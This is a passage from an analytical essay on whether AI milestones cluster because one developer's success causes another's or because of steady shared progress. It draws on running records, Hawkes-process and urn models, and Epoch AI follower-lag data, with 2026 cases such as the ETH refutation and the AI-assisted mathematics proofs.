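The best evidence that Bannister's example helped another runner is Landy's improvement. Landy's best time before Bannister's race was 4:02.0, and in three attempts in early 1954 he ran 4:02.4, 4:02.6 and 4:02.6. Less than seven weeks after Bannister's race, he beat his previous best by four seconds. But he had moved from Australia to Finland, so his improvement may have come from better racing conditions.

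In *The Belief Effect...Actually*, Magness argues that a success inspires mainly training partners and close rivals, who can see the successful person as someone like themselves. Bannister, Chataway and Hewson, three of the first five men to run a mile in under four minutes, shared a coach, and Chataway had set the pace in Bannister's record race. In an experiment Magness describes, researchers deceived cyclists about the speed of an on-screen opponent. The cyclists beat their personal bests when the opponent was 2% faster than those bests, but did much worse when it was 5% faster. Two per cent of a four-minute mile is almost five seconds, so belief could have helped a runner through the last second or two. But runners with the same coach also share training methods, so we can't tell from these three how much belief contributed. War and recovery explain most of the pattern, and any effect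 of Bannister's example was probably limited to a few men who were already close to four minutes.

### How clusters form without influence

Two developers who are two ECI points apart and improve at 14 points a year will cross any threshold 52 days apart, even if neither influences the other. The same arithmetic applies to a larger group. If all the competitors improve at speed v, and their levels at any moment have a standard deviation of s, their crossing dates have a standard deviation of

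s / v.

If s is 3 ECI points, the standard deviation is 6 months when everyone improves by 6 points a year and 2.6 months when everyone improves by 14. The table also gives the average waits for five competitors whose levels follow a bell curve.

| | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of crossing dates | 6.0 months | 2.6 months |
| Average wait from first to second crossing | 4.0 months | 1.7 months |
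| Average wait from first to fifth crossing | 14 months | 6 months |

Faster progress brings developers' successes closer together in time even if one success doesn't influence another. The ECI frontier's pace rose from 6.4 to 14.2 points a year, so if the gaps in capability between developers stayed the same, their crossing dates should be less than half as far apart as before. Shorter waits after 2024 therefore suggest that developers now copy one another faster only if the waits shrank by more than this.

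Competitors don't all improve at exactly the same speed, and the differences matter more for distant thresholds. If speeds have a standard deviation of u, are unrelated to levels, and the average competitor is D points short of the threshold, the standard deviation of the crossing dates is roughly

√((s/v)² + (D·u/v²)²).

With s = 3, v = 14 and u = 2, this comes to 3.1 months for a threshold one year away and almost 6 months for one three years away.

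The same model can explain why Landy followed so soon. At the end of 1953 he and Bannister had the same best time, 4:02.0. Two runners at the same level who improve at the same rate should break four minutes at about the same time, even if neither hears about the other.

### Models in which one success causes another

To represent influence, we need a hazard rate that rises after each success. Statisticians use the *Hawkes process*, or self-exciting process, which they also apply to earthquakes, epidemics and financial trading. Its hazard rate is

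λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ α·e^(−β(t − tᵢ)).

The background rate μ(t) accounts for successes that would happen anyway. The sum runs over all past successes, which happened at times tᵢ. Each one adds α to the hazard, and this addition fades at rate β. On average, a success directly causes α/β others. Statisticians call this number the *branching ratio*, n.

Suppose the background rate is 0.1 successes a month, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4. A success then triples the hazard to 0.3 a month, and half of the increase is gone after 1.7 months. The chance of another success within three months is 48%, compared with 26% at the background rate alone. The branching ratio is 0.5, meaning each success directly triggers an average of 0.5 others. Those can trigger more, so each background success leads to one extra success on average.

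When n is above 1, each success causes more than one other, and the number of successes grows exponentially. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, shows that this growth can last for a limited time and then stop, as it does in an epidemic. A burst of breakthroughs could in principle grow and stop in the same way.

#### An urn that grows

Some discoveries may lead to others by opening up possibilities that did not exist before. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, represent this with an urn of coloured balls and repeat three steps:

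1. Draw a ball at random and record its colour.
2. Put it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour, which makes familiar things more likely to come up again.
3. If the colour has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a completely new colour.

The balls in the last step stand for the new possibilities. When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours drawn after N draws grows roughly as

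N^(ν/ρ).

If ν is 2 and ρ is 4, for example, going from 100 draws to 10,000 multiplies the number of colours by ten. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares this with an older urn model by Hoppe, in which one novelty does not make others more likely. In Hoppe's model, the number of colours grows with the logarithm of N, so the same increase in draws only doubles it.

Even in the growing urn, new colours make up a smaller share of the draws over time when ν is below ρ. Breakthroughs can therefore lead to one another even as they take more and more attempts. If the number of attempts per year rises fast enough, they can also become more frequent.

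A second version of the model gives related balls a better chance of being drawn next, so novelties on the same theme come in runs. Tria and colleagues looked for such runs in the words of texts, the songs people played online, edits to Wikipedia pages and the tags people attached to photographs and files. In all four, related events were closer together than in randomly shuffled versions of the same sequences.

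That result is consistent with triggering but doesn't prove it. If a singer goes on tour, many people may discover several of the singer's songs that week without one song leading them to another. Shuffling breaks up this cluster too. Tria and colleagues also acknowledge that they could observe only the events that happened, not the possibilities each novelty opened. And hearing a song for the first time is much easier than proving a theorem, so the strength of the effect in their data is a poor guide to its strength among inventions.

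A better test for AI milestones would keep the dates fixed and shuffle only the fields, such as mathematics, coding and biology. If successes in the same field were closer together in time than they usually are after shuffling, a rise shared by all fields could not explain it, but a cause confined to one field, such as a better library of computer-checked theorems, still could.

### Separating influence from a shared rise

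A shared rise in the background rate is easy to mistake for influence. Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at random at a rate of one a year for five years and then six a year for another five, and that none causes another. On average there are 35 breakthroughs in ten years, or 3.5 a year. But 30 of the 35 fall in the fast period, so the average rate just after a breakthrough is

(5 × 1 + 30 × 6) / 35 = 5.3 a year.

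An analyst who assumed that breakthroughs occur at a constant background rate would find them 50% more frequent than usual after a breakthrough, and might conclude that one breakthrough causes others.

This error can be large. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) fitted a Hawkes process to sequences of random events whose average rate changed from one stretch to the next. No event caused another, so the true branching ratio was zero, but the estimate came out close to 1. Letting the background rate vary isn't enough if it can vary only slowly. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) found that an overly smooth background made the branching ratio in financial trading look too high.

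Sornette's later method uses the data to distinguish a burst of triggering from a surge in the background. In simulations with only a background surge, it wrongly detected a burst of triggering less than 1% of the time. But a wrong assumption about how long influence lasts can make a background surge look like triggering. The method also needs many events, and the influence of one event must fade on a different timescale from changes in the background. Both requirements are hard to meet with AI milestones. If it takes six months to copy a method, and new chips also raise everyone's capability over six months, it is hard to separate the two effects using the dates alone.

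Even if the causes of every milestone were known, there would be too few milestones to estimate the branching ratio precisely. If ten successes had directly caused five others, the estimate would be 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.22, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

An analyst therefore needs data besides the dates of the successes. The table lists observations that should differ between the two explanations.

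| Evidence | A shared cause raises μ(t) | One success causes others |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' progress before the first success | may already be speeding up | stays on its earlier path |
| Rivals' progress afterwards | no change tied to the date of the success | speeds up once rivals have had time to react |
| Competitors who could not learn from the success | speed up as much as the rest | speed up less or not at all |
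| Records of rivals' work | projects began before the success | projects began or changed direction after it |

Records of who influenced whom are especially valuable. Sornette applied the new method to the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, in South Korea, and the results agreed with contact tracing, in which health workers establish who infected whom. The method also dated the collapse in transmission to 28 May or earlier. New cases peaked after that because people who had already caught the virus were still falling ill. AI successes may lag behind their causes in the same way. A model released this month may use a method its developer learned about last year, so an analyst should look for the influence at the time the work changed.

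### Discoveries that several people made independently

Many successes in the history of science came close together without one influencing another. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, which both Newton and Leibniz developed. They argued that an invention becomes almost inevitable once a culture has the knowledge it requires. The sociologist Robert Merton examined 264 such cases in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He suggested that many discoveries made by only one person would have been made by others too if the first publication had not cut their work short.

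The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton asked in *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979) whether chance could produce the same pattern. Suppose that many people work on each possible discovery, and that each has a small, independent chance of making it. If the average number of people who succeed is m, the chance that exactly k people succeed is

e^(−m) · m^k / k!

Simonton collected 579 discoveries with more than one discoverer. They had 2.29 discoverers on average, which corresponds to m = 0.76. The table compares his counts with those the formula gives for this value.

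| Independent discoverers | Cases on Simonton's list | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 449 | 442 |
| 3 | 104 | 112 |
| 4 | 18 | 21 |
| 5 or more | 8 | 4 |

Chance accounts for the counts well, apart from a few extra cases with five or more discoverers. The counts also cast doubt on the idea that each discovery is inevitable. If each discovery had a 95% chance of being made, m would be 3, and the list should contain as many cases with three discoverers as with two. It contains fewer than a quarter as many. At m = 0.76, 47% of the possible discoveries are never made, and another 36% are made by only one person each.

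The close fit does not prove that discoverers succeed purely by luck, because historians record famous cases more often than obscure ones and nobody can count the discoveries that never happened. The formula also does not describe timing, and many "simultaneous" discoveries were not tightly clustered. Merton found that only about a fifth of the pairs came within a year of each other, while about a third were ten or more years apart.

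These lists are a useful baseline because their compilers tried to include only independent work. So when two laboratories announce similar results in the same year, the timing alone is weak evidence that one influenced the other. The baseline may not apply directly to AI benchmarks, though. Scientists often stop working on a discovery after reading that someone else has made it, since there is little credit for being second, but an AI company still wants to match a rival's score because it has products to sell.

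### A test for clustering

The s/v model suggests a direct test of whether a first success made the followers faster:

1. Choose the milestone and list everyone who was trying to reach it, including those who never did.
2. Fit each follower's path using only results from before the first crossing.
3. Extend each path to the milestone to get a predicted date and an interval.
4. Subtract each actual crossing date from the predicted one. A positive difference means that the follower arrived early.
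5. Repeat the test at ordinary thresholds nearby, and for competitors who could not have learned from the first success.

Suppose a leader reaches an ECI of 160 when a follower is at 152 and improving at 14 points a year. The follower needs another 8 points, so we should expect it to reach 160 after 209 days. If it gets there after 150 days, it is 59 days early. But if the follower's models typically land two points above or below its trend, the date can easily be off by 52 days in either direction, so one early arrival of this size is weak evidence that the leader influenced the follower.

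Adding more followers strengthens the evidence only to a limited extent because developers' errors are correlated, much like scores on different benchmarks. If five followers arrived 59 days early on average and their errors were independent, the standard error of the average would be 23 days, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard error rises to 43 days, and the followers would have to arrive almost three months early on average to provide good evidence. Uncertainty about each follower's speed would raise that requirement further.

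The list of competitors has to include the failures because a list of only successes makes followers look faster than they were. The American Wes Santee ran a mile in 4:02.4 in 1953, almost as fast as Bannister and Landy that year, but Bring Back the Mile lists Don Bowden, in June 1957, as the first American to break four minutes. An analyst who included Landy and left out Santee would overestimate how much Bannister's example helped. For AI, the analysis also has to keep developers that have not yet reached the milestone, just as AI Impacts kept the conjectures that were still open.

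Repeating the test at ordinary thresholds shows whether the famous one is special. If followers arrive early after someone reaches an ECI of 157, as they do after someone reaches 160, their progress may be speeding up in a way that the fitted lines missed, or they may be learning from one another all the time. In either case, the famous threshold has no special effect.

#### Thresholds that people choose because they are famous

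Barriers often become famous because they stood for a long time, so the well-known examples tend to be ones in which progress had stalled. Progress is faster after a stall than during it, whatever ended the stall. Speakers tell the story of the four-minute mile and ignore the 14-minute 5,000 metres, after which the record did not improve for 12 years. An analyst can avoid this bias by choosing the thresholds before looking at the dates, or by testing every whole number on the scale.

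#### Common causes

New equipment can lead to many more successes long after a barrier is first broken. In the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, often fewer than ten American men a year ran their first sub-four-minute mile. CNN (2023) reports that 64 did so in 2022 and another 63 by early May 2023, and that Track and Field News attributed the surge to advances in shoe technology. These runners had known since childhood that a four-minute mile was possible, so news of Bannister's success can't explain the increase.

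The marathon has an even tighter cluster. Michigan Public's *Kenya's Sabastian Sawe is first person to run sub-2-hour marathon* (2026) reports that Sawe won the London Marathon on 26 April 2026 in 1:59:30 and that Yomif Kejelcha finished in 1:59:41. Kejelcha was only 11 seconds behind, so seeing Sawe break two hours could hardly have changed his result. The two men shared a course, the weather and each other's pace. World Athletics' *Feysa and Kipruto triumph in swift Chicago races* (2026) reports that the winner of the Chicago Marathon in October took 2:01:09, slower than the world record Sawe had broken. One race doesn't rule out many more runners breaking two hours later, but the gap between Chicago and London fits the idea that conditions in London mattered.

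A published training method is hard to classify because it may be a shared cause of several AI developers' successes or the way one developer's success causes another's. The analyst has to ask whether the method became public because of the first success or would have appeared anyway.

#### Delayed announcements

Announcement dates can cluster even when the underlying successes do not. Suppose one laboratory solves a problem in January and another in March, and both keep quiet while they check the work. The first announces its result in June, and the second hurries out its own a week later, although the solutions were about two months apart. The first announcement affected when the second laboratory published, but not when it solved the problem. Dated drafts, computer logs or internal test results can help distinguish faster publication from faster progress.

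Competitors may also hurry because they expect a rival to succeed. Bannister had followed Landy's attempts and knew that Landy would try again in Finland, so he decided to make his own attempt soon. Landy may therefore have influenced the date of the first sub-four-minute mile before running one himself. A test that only measures whether followers arrive early would miss this influence, because it treats the date of the first breakthrough as fixed.

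## How soon other developers match a first success

A *follower lag* is the time between one developer first reaching a milestone and another reaching it. In running, John Landy broke the four-minute mile 46 days after Roger Bannister did. On the ECI, recent follower lags have ranged from about seven weeks to about a year, which is roughly what steady progress would produce.

### How long a lead lasts

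Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed at the top of the ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days, while o1 took the lead in December 2024 and held it for 98. Seventeen models led between the time GPT-4 lost the top spot and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Some changes at the top came from differences smaller than the measurement error, so counting only differences larger than the error would lengthen several of the leads.

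A model can also lose its lead because its own developer releases something better. OpenAI ended three of the six longest leads on Epoch AI's list by replacing its own models: o1 replaced o1-mini, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, OpenAI held first place for 596 of the 635 days between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026. Google held it for 16 days in spring 2025 and 23 days late that year. A typical model led for about seven weeks, while OpenAI led for six to seven months at a time. To find out how soon rivals catch up, a forecaster therefore has to measure leads by developer instead of by model.

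*Open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, take longer to catch up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the frontier was not significantly ahead of it. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the frontier. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which takes almost seven months to close at 14.2 points a year. An earlier calculation, for January 2023 to October 2025, gave a lag of three months. The frontier now rises faster, so each month of lag is also a larger gap in capability than before.

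Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this average and the previous one cover many of the same models. The longest gap came after GPT-4. Epoch AI counted two models as equal if their scores were within one point, and by that rule a Chinese model first matched GPT-4 in May 2024. Using the September 2026 scores without the one-point allowance, the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, a gap of 18 months.

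### Who followed GPT-4 and GPT-5

The table uses the September data to list the first eight developers other than OpenAI to reach GPT-4's score of 126.2, and the first eight to reach GPT-5's score of 150. It gives the number of days each took after OpenAI released the model. The last column divides the wait for GPT-4's score by the wait for GPT-5's.

| Follower | After GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | After GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | Ratio |
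|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Anthropic, 352 | Google, 103 | 3.4 |
| 2nd | Google, 427 | Anthropic, 182 | 2.3 |
| 3rd | Meta, 497 | xAI, 194 | 2.6 |
| 4th | Mistral, 498 | Z.ai, 243 | 2.0 |
| 5th | Alibaba, 555 | Meta, 244 | 2.3 |
| 6th | Microsoft, 639 | Moonshot, 256 | 2.5 |
| 7th | xAI, 639 | Alibaba, 285 | 2.2 |
| 8th | DeepSeek, 653 | Thinking Machines, 342 | 1.9 |

In the first column, almost a year passed before Anthropic matched GPT-4, and seven more developers did so within the next ten months. This resembles the story of the four-minute mile, but steady progress also produces a long wait followed by a cluster, because most competitors are near the middle of the field, so they reach the same level at around the same time.

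The waits after GPT-5 were much shorter, and faster progress at the frontier alone accounts for nearly all of the change. The frontier's pace had risen by a factor of 2.2, which should shorten the waits by about the same factor, and the median ratio in the table is 2.3.

Only the first ratio, 3.4, stands out, and GPT-4's six-month lead over its trend line can explain it, since GPT-5 was almost exactly on its own line. If we count Anthropic's wait to match GPT-4 from September 2023, when the trend line reached GPT-4's level, it falls to 170 days and the median of the eight ratios falls to 1.6. The waits have then shrunk by less than the change of pace predicts, so there is still no sign that developers are copying faster.

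#### Each developer's own gap

We can also predict each developer's crossing separately, starting from its best score on the day OpenAI released GPT-5 and assuming it then improved at the frontier's pace of 14.2 points a year. We leave out Z.ai and Thinking Machines because neither had a scored model by that date.

| Developer | Best ECI on 7 August 2025 | Predicted days to 150 | Actual days |
|---|---|---|---|
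| xAI | 146.9 | 79 | 194 |
| Google | 145.8 | 107 | 103 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 135 | 285 |
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 143 | 182 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 207 | 358 |
| Moonshot | 140.6 | 242 | 256 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 436 | 244 |

Five of GPT-5's seven rivals in the table arrived late, and the average for all seven was 39 days late. If GPT-5's success had sped them up, they should have arrived early. Some of the lateness may just be the wait for each developer's next release, but the table still gives no reason to think that GPT-5 sped up the others.

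Meta is the exception because it was more than six months early. It had been much further behind than the others, and a developer that is far behind can often catch up faster than the leader advances. Meta had also recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals in the summer of 2025, and they may have brought knowledge with them. This is the clearest such case on the list. But Meta was also spending heavily on chips at the time, and one company's result is not enough to separate these causes.

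Small changes in the scores can move individual lags by months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 after 109 days, with a 90% interval from 148.0 to 152.7. If it had scored 0.03 points higher, it would have reached the threshold of 150, and Anthropic's lag would be 109 days instead of 182. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 150.85 in the September data but 149.94 in the earlier data that Epoch AI used for open-weight models. If the earlier figure were right, Z.ai would not have passed 150 until GLM-5.2 in June 2026, after 313 days. The lag for a single developer at a single threshold is therefore much less reliable than the overall pattern.

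### Near-simultaneous successes

#### Reasoning models after o1

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December. DeepSeek released the full R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February.

All of these developers knew about o1. OpenAI had announced that training with reinforcement learning and letting the model think for longer both raised o1's scores, but it hid the model's raw reasoning and did not publish the training method. DeepSeek did publish a method, along with R1's weights. Anthropic released its model only 35 days later, so it is unlikely to have started from DeepSeek's paper.

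Knowing about o1 did not necessarily help Anthropic match it sooner. One way to check is to estimate when Anthropic would have reached o1-mini's score of 136.6 without that influence. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, Anthropic's best score rose at 11.4 points a year. At that pace, it would have reached 136.6 around 19 January 2025, which makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet 36 days late. The slower non-reasoning trend of 6.4 points a year gives a date in early July 2025, which makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet 130 days early.

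Whether the result is positive or negative depends on which earlier pace we use as the baseline, and two Anthropic releases are too few to settle that choice. The release of o1 plausibly sped up rivals by pointing them to a method that worked, but we can't confirm this from the scores.

#### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. This earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July.

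Google succeeded independently of OpenAI. The Olympiad's own graders had marked the Google model's answers, and Google said it had waited to announce the result at the organisers' request. Google had also come close a year earlier, when its systems scored 28 points, one short of gold.

The contest's timing explains most of the coincidence. Students sat the 2025 papers on 15 and 16 July, and no developer could attempt the problems before then. If one developer had become good enough the previous autumn and the other in June, both successes would still have come in the same week. An annual test can hide a lag of up to a year between developers.

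#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October 2026 that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a 1999 conjecture about 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. Under the hypothesis, the exponent in any algorithm's running time grows at least in proportion to n.

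Both models had found their algorithms on the same day, ten days earlier. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the core algorithm to 16 October and describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) gives the same date for OpenAI's model and reports that an OpenAI team then spent ten days rewriting an unreadable first version.

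The results are also alike. Both papers give a running time of

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

in which the exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's algorithm counts the settings that work, a harder task than finding out whether one exists, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, describes OpenAI's as a counting algorithm too. Two models that learned from the same published mathematics could well arrive at the same approach. A leak could also produce this resemblance, but there is no evidence of one, and a leak would have had to take effect within a day.

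The shared date is less surprising than the 27-year wait suggests, because neither company had a model capable of the refutation for most of that time. If both companies' models become able to solve a problem in the same three-month period, and each finds its solution on a random day in that period, the chance that the days match is about 1 in 90. If the companies were working through 20 such problems, the chance of at least one match would be about 20%, and people would notice the match but forget the problems solved on different days.

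Anthropic's paper mentions OpenAI's result, so Anthropic knew of that result by the time it published. Either company may have chosen to announce on 26 October because of the other, but that would not change when either model succeeded.

#### The RSA factoring records

RSA numbers are products of two large primes, published as a challenge to factor them. The largest factored publicly had been an 829-bit number, in 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the coding agent Devin on 3 September 2026, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September.

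Weis could have known of Lu's record before finishing, but the dates don't show whether he started before or after it. Weis's 896-bit number was also harder, taking about 2.6 times as much calculation to factor as Lu's 862-bit one, by the standard estimate for the best known method. Both men used AI agents to adapt existing open-source software to graphics chips, and both ran it on idle machines. A new tool reaching both of them at about the same time would be enough to explain two records in 16 days after six years without one, though Lu's success may also have hurried Weis.

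### When the second group did react to the first

The best evidence that one group influenced another comes from a case in which the first group had not yet published. In early September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that he and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had made significant progress on the problem in August, and that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before they could publish.

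OpenAI confirms part of this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admits in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematical problem. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote. OpenAI also wrote in a blog post that rumours prompted it to try the open Millennium Prize problems, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem*.

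OpenAI disputes that it learned anything about the method. Altman says the two approaches appear to be different. OpenAI says it did not look at the pair's user data, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data derived from their use of its products helped improve its models. The news alone was enough to start the project, whether or not OpenAI learned anything about the method.

OpenAI announced first, although the other group had influenced it. A forecaster working from announcement dates would therefore mistake OpenAI for the leader.

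A second example is the unit distance problem, an Erdős problem open since 1946. After OpenAI's model solved it, Anthropic employees gave it to Claude Mythos, which also solved it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, they ran separate copies of the model, had one copy summarise the ideas that emerged, and passed the summary to further copies. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model. The Anthropic engineer Sholto Douglas called this a sign of "serious overhang", meaning that models can already make discoveries that nobody has asked them to make.

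In both cases the first success probably changed when the second developer tried, more than what its model was able to do. Suppose a developer would have waited a time w before trying a problem, and then needs a time d to solve it. News of a rival's success removes the first part, so the lag falls from

w + d to d.

When a model can solve a problem in days but nobody has asked it to, the wait before someone tries, w, makes up almost the whole lag, so news of a first success can shorten the lag a lot. On a general index such as the ECI, every leading developer is already trying to raise its score, so w is close to zero and the news can shorten the lag very little. This may be why OpenAI's rivals did not speed up after GPT-5, although rumours did speed up work on Navier–Stokes.

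### Which explanations make the first success a cause

A first success causes a second only if the second would have come later without it. If developers succeed close together because they share hardware and ideas, the first success is not the cause. Shared hardware and ideas fit the ECI data best as an explanation, because they predict that lags shrink as progress speeds up.

News that something is possible helps other developers do it too, but only if their models are already nearly strong enough.

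A published method can also help weaker developers. DeepSeek's paper and weights gave others a worked example of how to build a reasoning model, and if a laboratory succeeded by starting from them, R1 would deserve part of the credit. OpenAI would deserve some too if DeepSeek would not have built R1 without o1. Several laboratories were already experimenting with reinforcement learning, so some of the knowledge would probably have become public anyway.

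Training on a rival's outputs, often called *distillation*, depends most directly on the first success, because the follower needs access to the leader's model. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, which showed that the technique works, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs of DeepSeek using OpenAI's models in this way. Followers that rely on distillation should cross a threshold only after they can query the leader's model, and should tend to score at or below its level. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the first rival past 150, scored three points above GPT-5, so distillation from GPT-5 explains at most a small part of its result.

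Staff who change employers can take unpublished methods with them. If those methods came out of the first success, that success would be a cause of the second. A researcher who left before the breakthrough may have taken the same general ideas, in which case the two successes would share a cause.

The remaining explanation, that a developer holds a finished result until a rival publishes, changes only the dates of the announcements.

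These explanations can apply together, and their importance depends on the milestone. For a score that all developers are pursuing, a forecaster should start from how far each developer is from it and how fast each is improving, and predict a shorter lag only for a specific reason, such as a newly published method. For a single famous problem, the forecaster should look for other developers that have a strong enough model but have not yet tried the problem, since they may solve it within days or weeks.

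### Why the true lags may be longer

The ECI lags run from one public release to another. If the leader and the follower both keep a model private for a while, then

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

If OpenAI had held GPT-5 for 120 days before release and Google had held Gemini 3 Pro for 30, for example, the true lag would be 193 days rather than the public 103. If Google had held its model longer than OpenAI did, the true lag would be shorter than the public one. But Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, which suggests that public scores more often understate the gap between them and open-weight developers.

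Epoch AI gives another reason to suspect a larger gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. An open model can therefore match frontier models' ECI scores before it matches their performance on unfamiliar work.

Chip controls could lengthen the lags of Chinese developers in particular. After GPT-5, the four Chinese developers that passed 150 took 286 days on average, while the five American followers took 213. This difference doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because the companies also differ in money, staff and starting point. The ECI data also has no period before the controls to compare with, because the United States introduced the main ones in October 2022, before the first model in the data.

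The controls would matter most if they slowed a follower's progress year after year. Moonshot was 9.4 points short of 150 when GPT-5 came out. At the frontier's pace it would have needed 242 days to reach 150, and it took 256. At half that pace it would have needed 485 days, and the leader would have gained almost 19 points by then. The lag in months stays constant only if the follower improves as fast as the leader, so a forecaster who expects tighter controls to slow followers should not simply carry the seven-month average forward.

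## How soon other tasks fall after a first success

After AI first succeeds at a task, how soon it succeeds at others depends on how much harder they are and how many are about equally hard. If many are, they can follow in quick succession after a long wait for the first success, even when AI improves at a constant speed. The time a rival takes to match the first success depends mainly on how far behind the rival is.

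### How a burst can happen at constant speed

Take 100 unsolved problems whose difficulties follow a bell curve with a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 8. Suppose a model solves every problem whose difficulty is below its ability, and that ability rises by 7 points every half-year. The expected number of solved problems at ability θ is

100 × Φ((θ − 180) / 8),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations from the mean. These numbers are illustrative. The pace resembles the ECI's, but nobody has measured the difficulty of unsolved problems on that scale.

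| Half-years after the first solution | Ability | Problems solved | New solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 167 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 174 | 23 | 18 |
| 3 | 181 | 55 | 32 |
| 4 | 188 | 84 | 29 |
| 5 | 195 | 97 | 13 |

Ability rises by 7 points each half-year, but the number of new solutions per half-year rises from 4 to 32 because the model reaches the part of the curve where most of the problems lie. An observer might wrongly conclude from the counts that progress had sped up eightfold or that each solution was helping with the next.

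The burst depends on the problems being similar in difficulty. With a standard deviation of 20 instead of 8, the model would have solved 16, 26, 38 and 52 problems at the first four levels of ability, a nearly steady pace. Chance also makes the burst less sharp. If it raises or lowers a model's ability by about 6 points on each problem, the effective standard deviation is √(8² + 6²) = 10, and the first four counts become 2, 10, 27 and 54.

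Such bursts also end. The last three problems in the example are harder than 195, and the hardest may take years more. A forecaster who assumes that the pace of the busiest half-year will continue would predict too early a date for finishing the list.

### The sequences of 2026

#### Mathematics

AI models had solved some obscure open problems before OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that its model had settled the unit distance problem. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model solved. More followed over the next six months.

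| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI announces its solution to the unit distance problem |
| early September | OpenAI announces its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem |
| October | OpenAI releases 706 results at once |
| 26 October | OpenAI publishes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture |
| by 12 November | Physicists affirm the Lean version of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof |
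| 20 November | Alpöge announces the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude |
| by 24 November | Anthropic posts a Lean proof that VP ≠ VNP |

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. According to Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026), OpenAI itself appointed the physicists who affirmed its proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. After the Riemann proof, 新智元 counted three solved Millennium Prize Problems and did not include the Yang–Mills proof.

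The waits between the best-known results got shorter. About three and a half months passed between the unit distance problem and Navier–Stokes, seven weeks between Navier–Stokes and local smoothing, and 25 days between local smoothing and Riemann. In the difficulty example, waits shorten like this even though the speed of progress stays the same. But the ECI frontier rose above its earlier trend that autumn, so faster progress probably contributed too.

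Few people expected further successes so soon. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

AI may not be the only reason the hypothesis was settled in 2026. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced the draft hours after Alpöge's proof, and mathematicians are still working through it. If the draft is correct, mathematics had advanced enough by about the same time for someone to prove the hypothesis without AI.

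#### Historical ciphers

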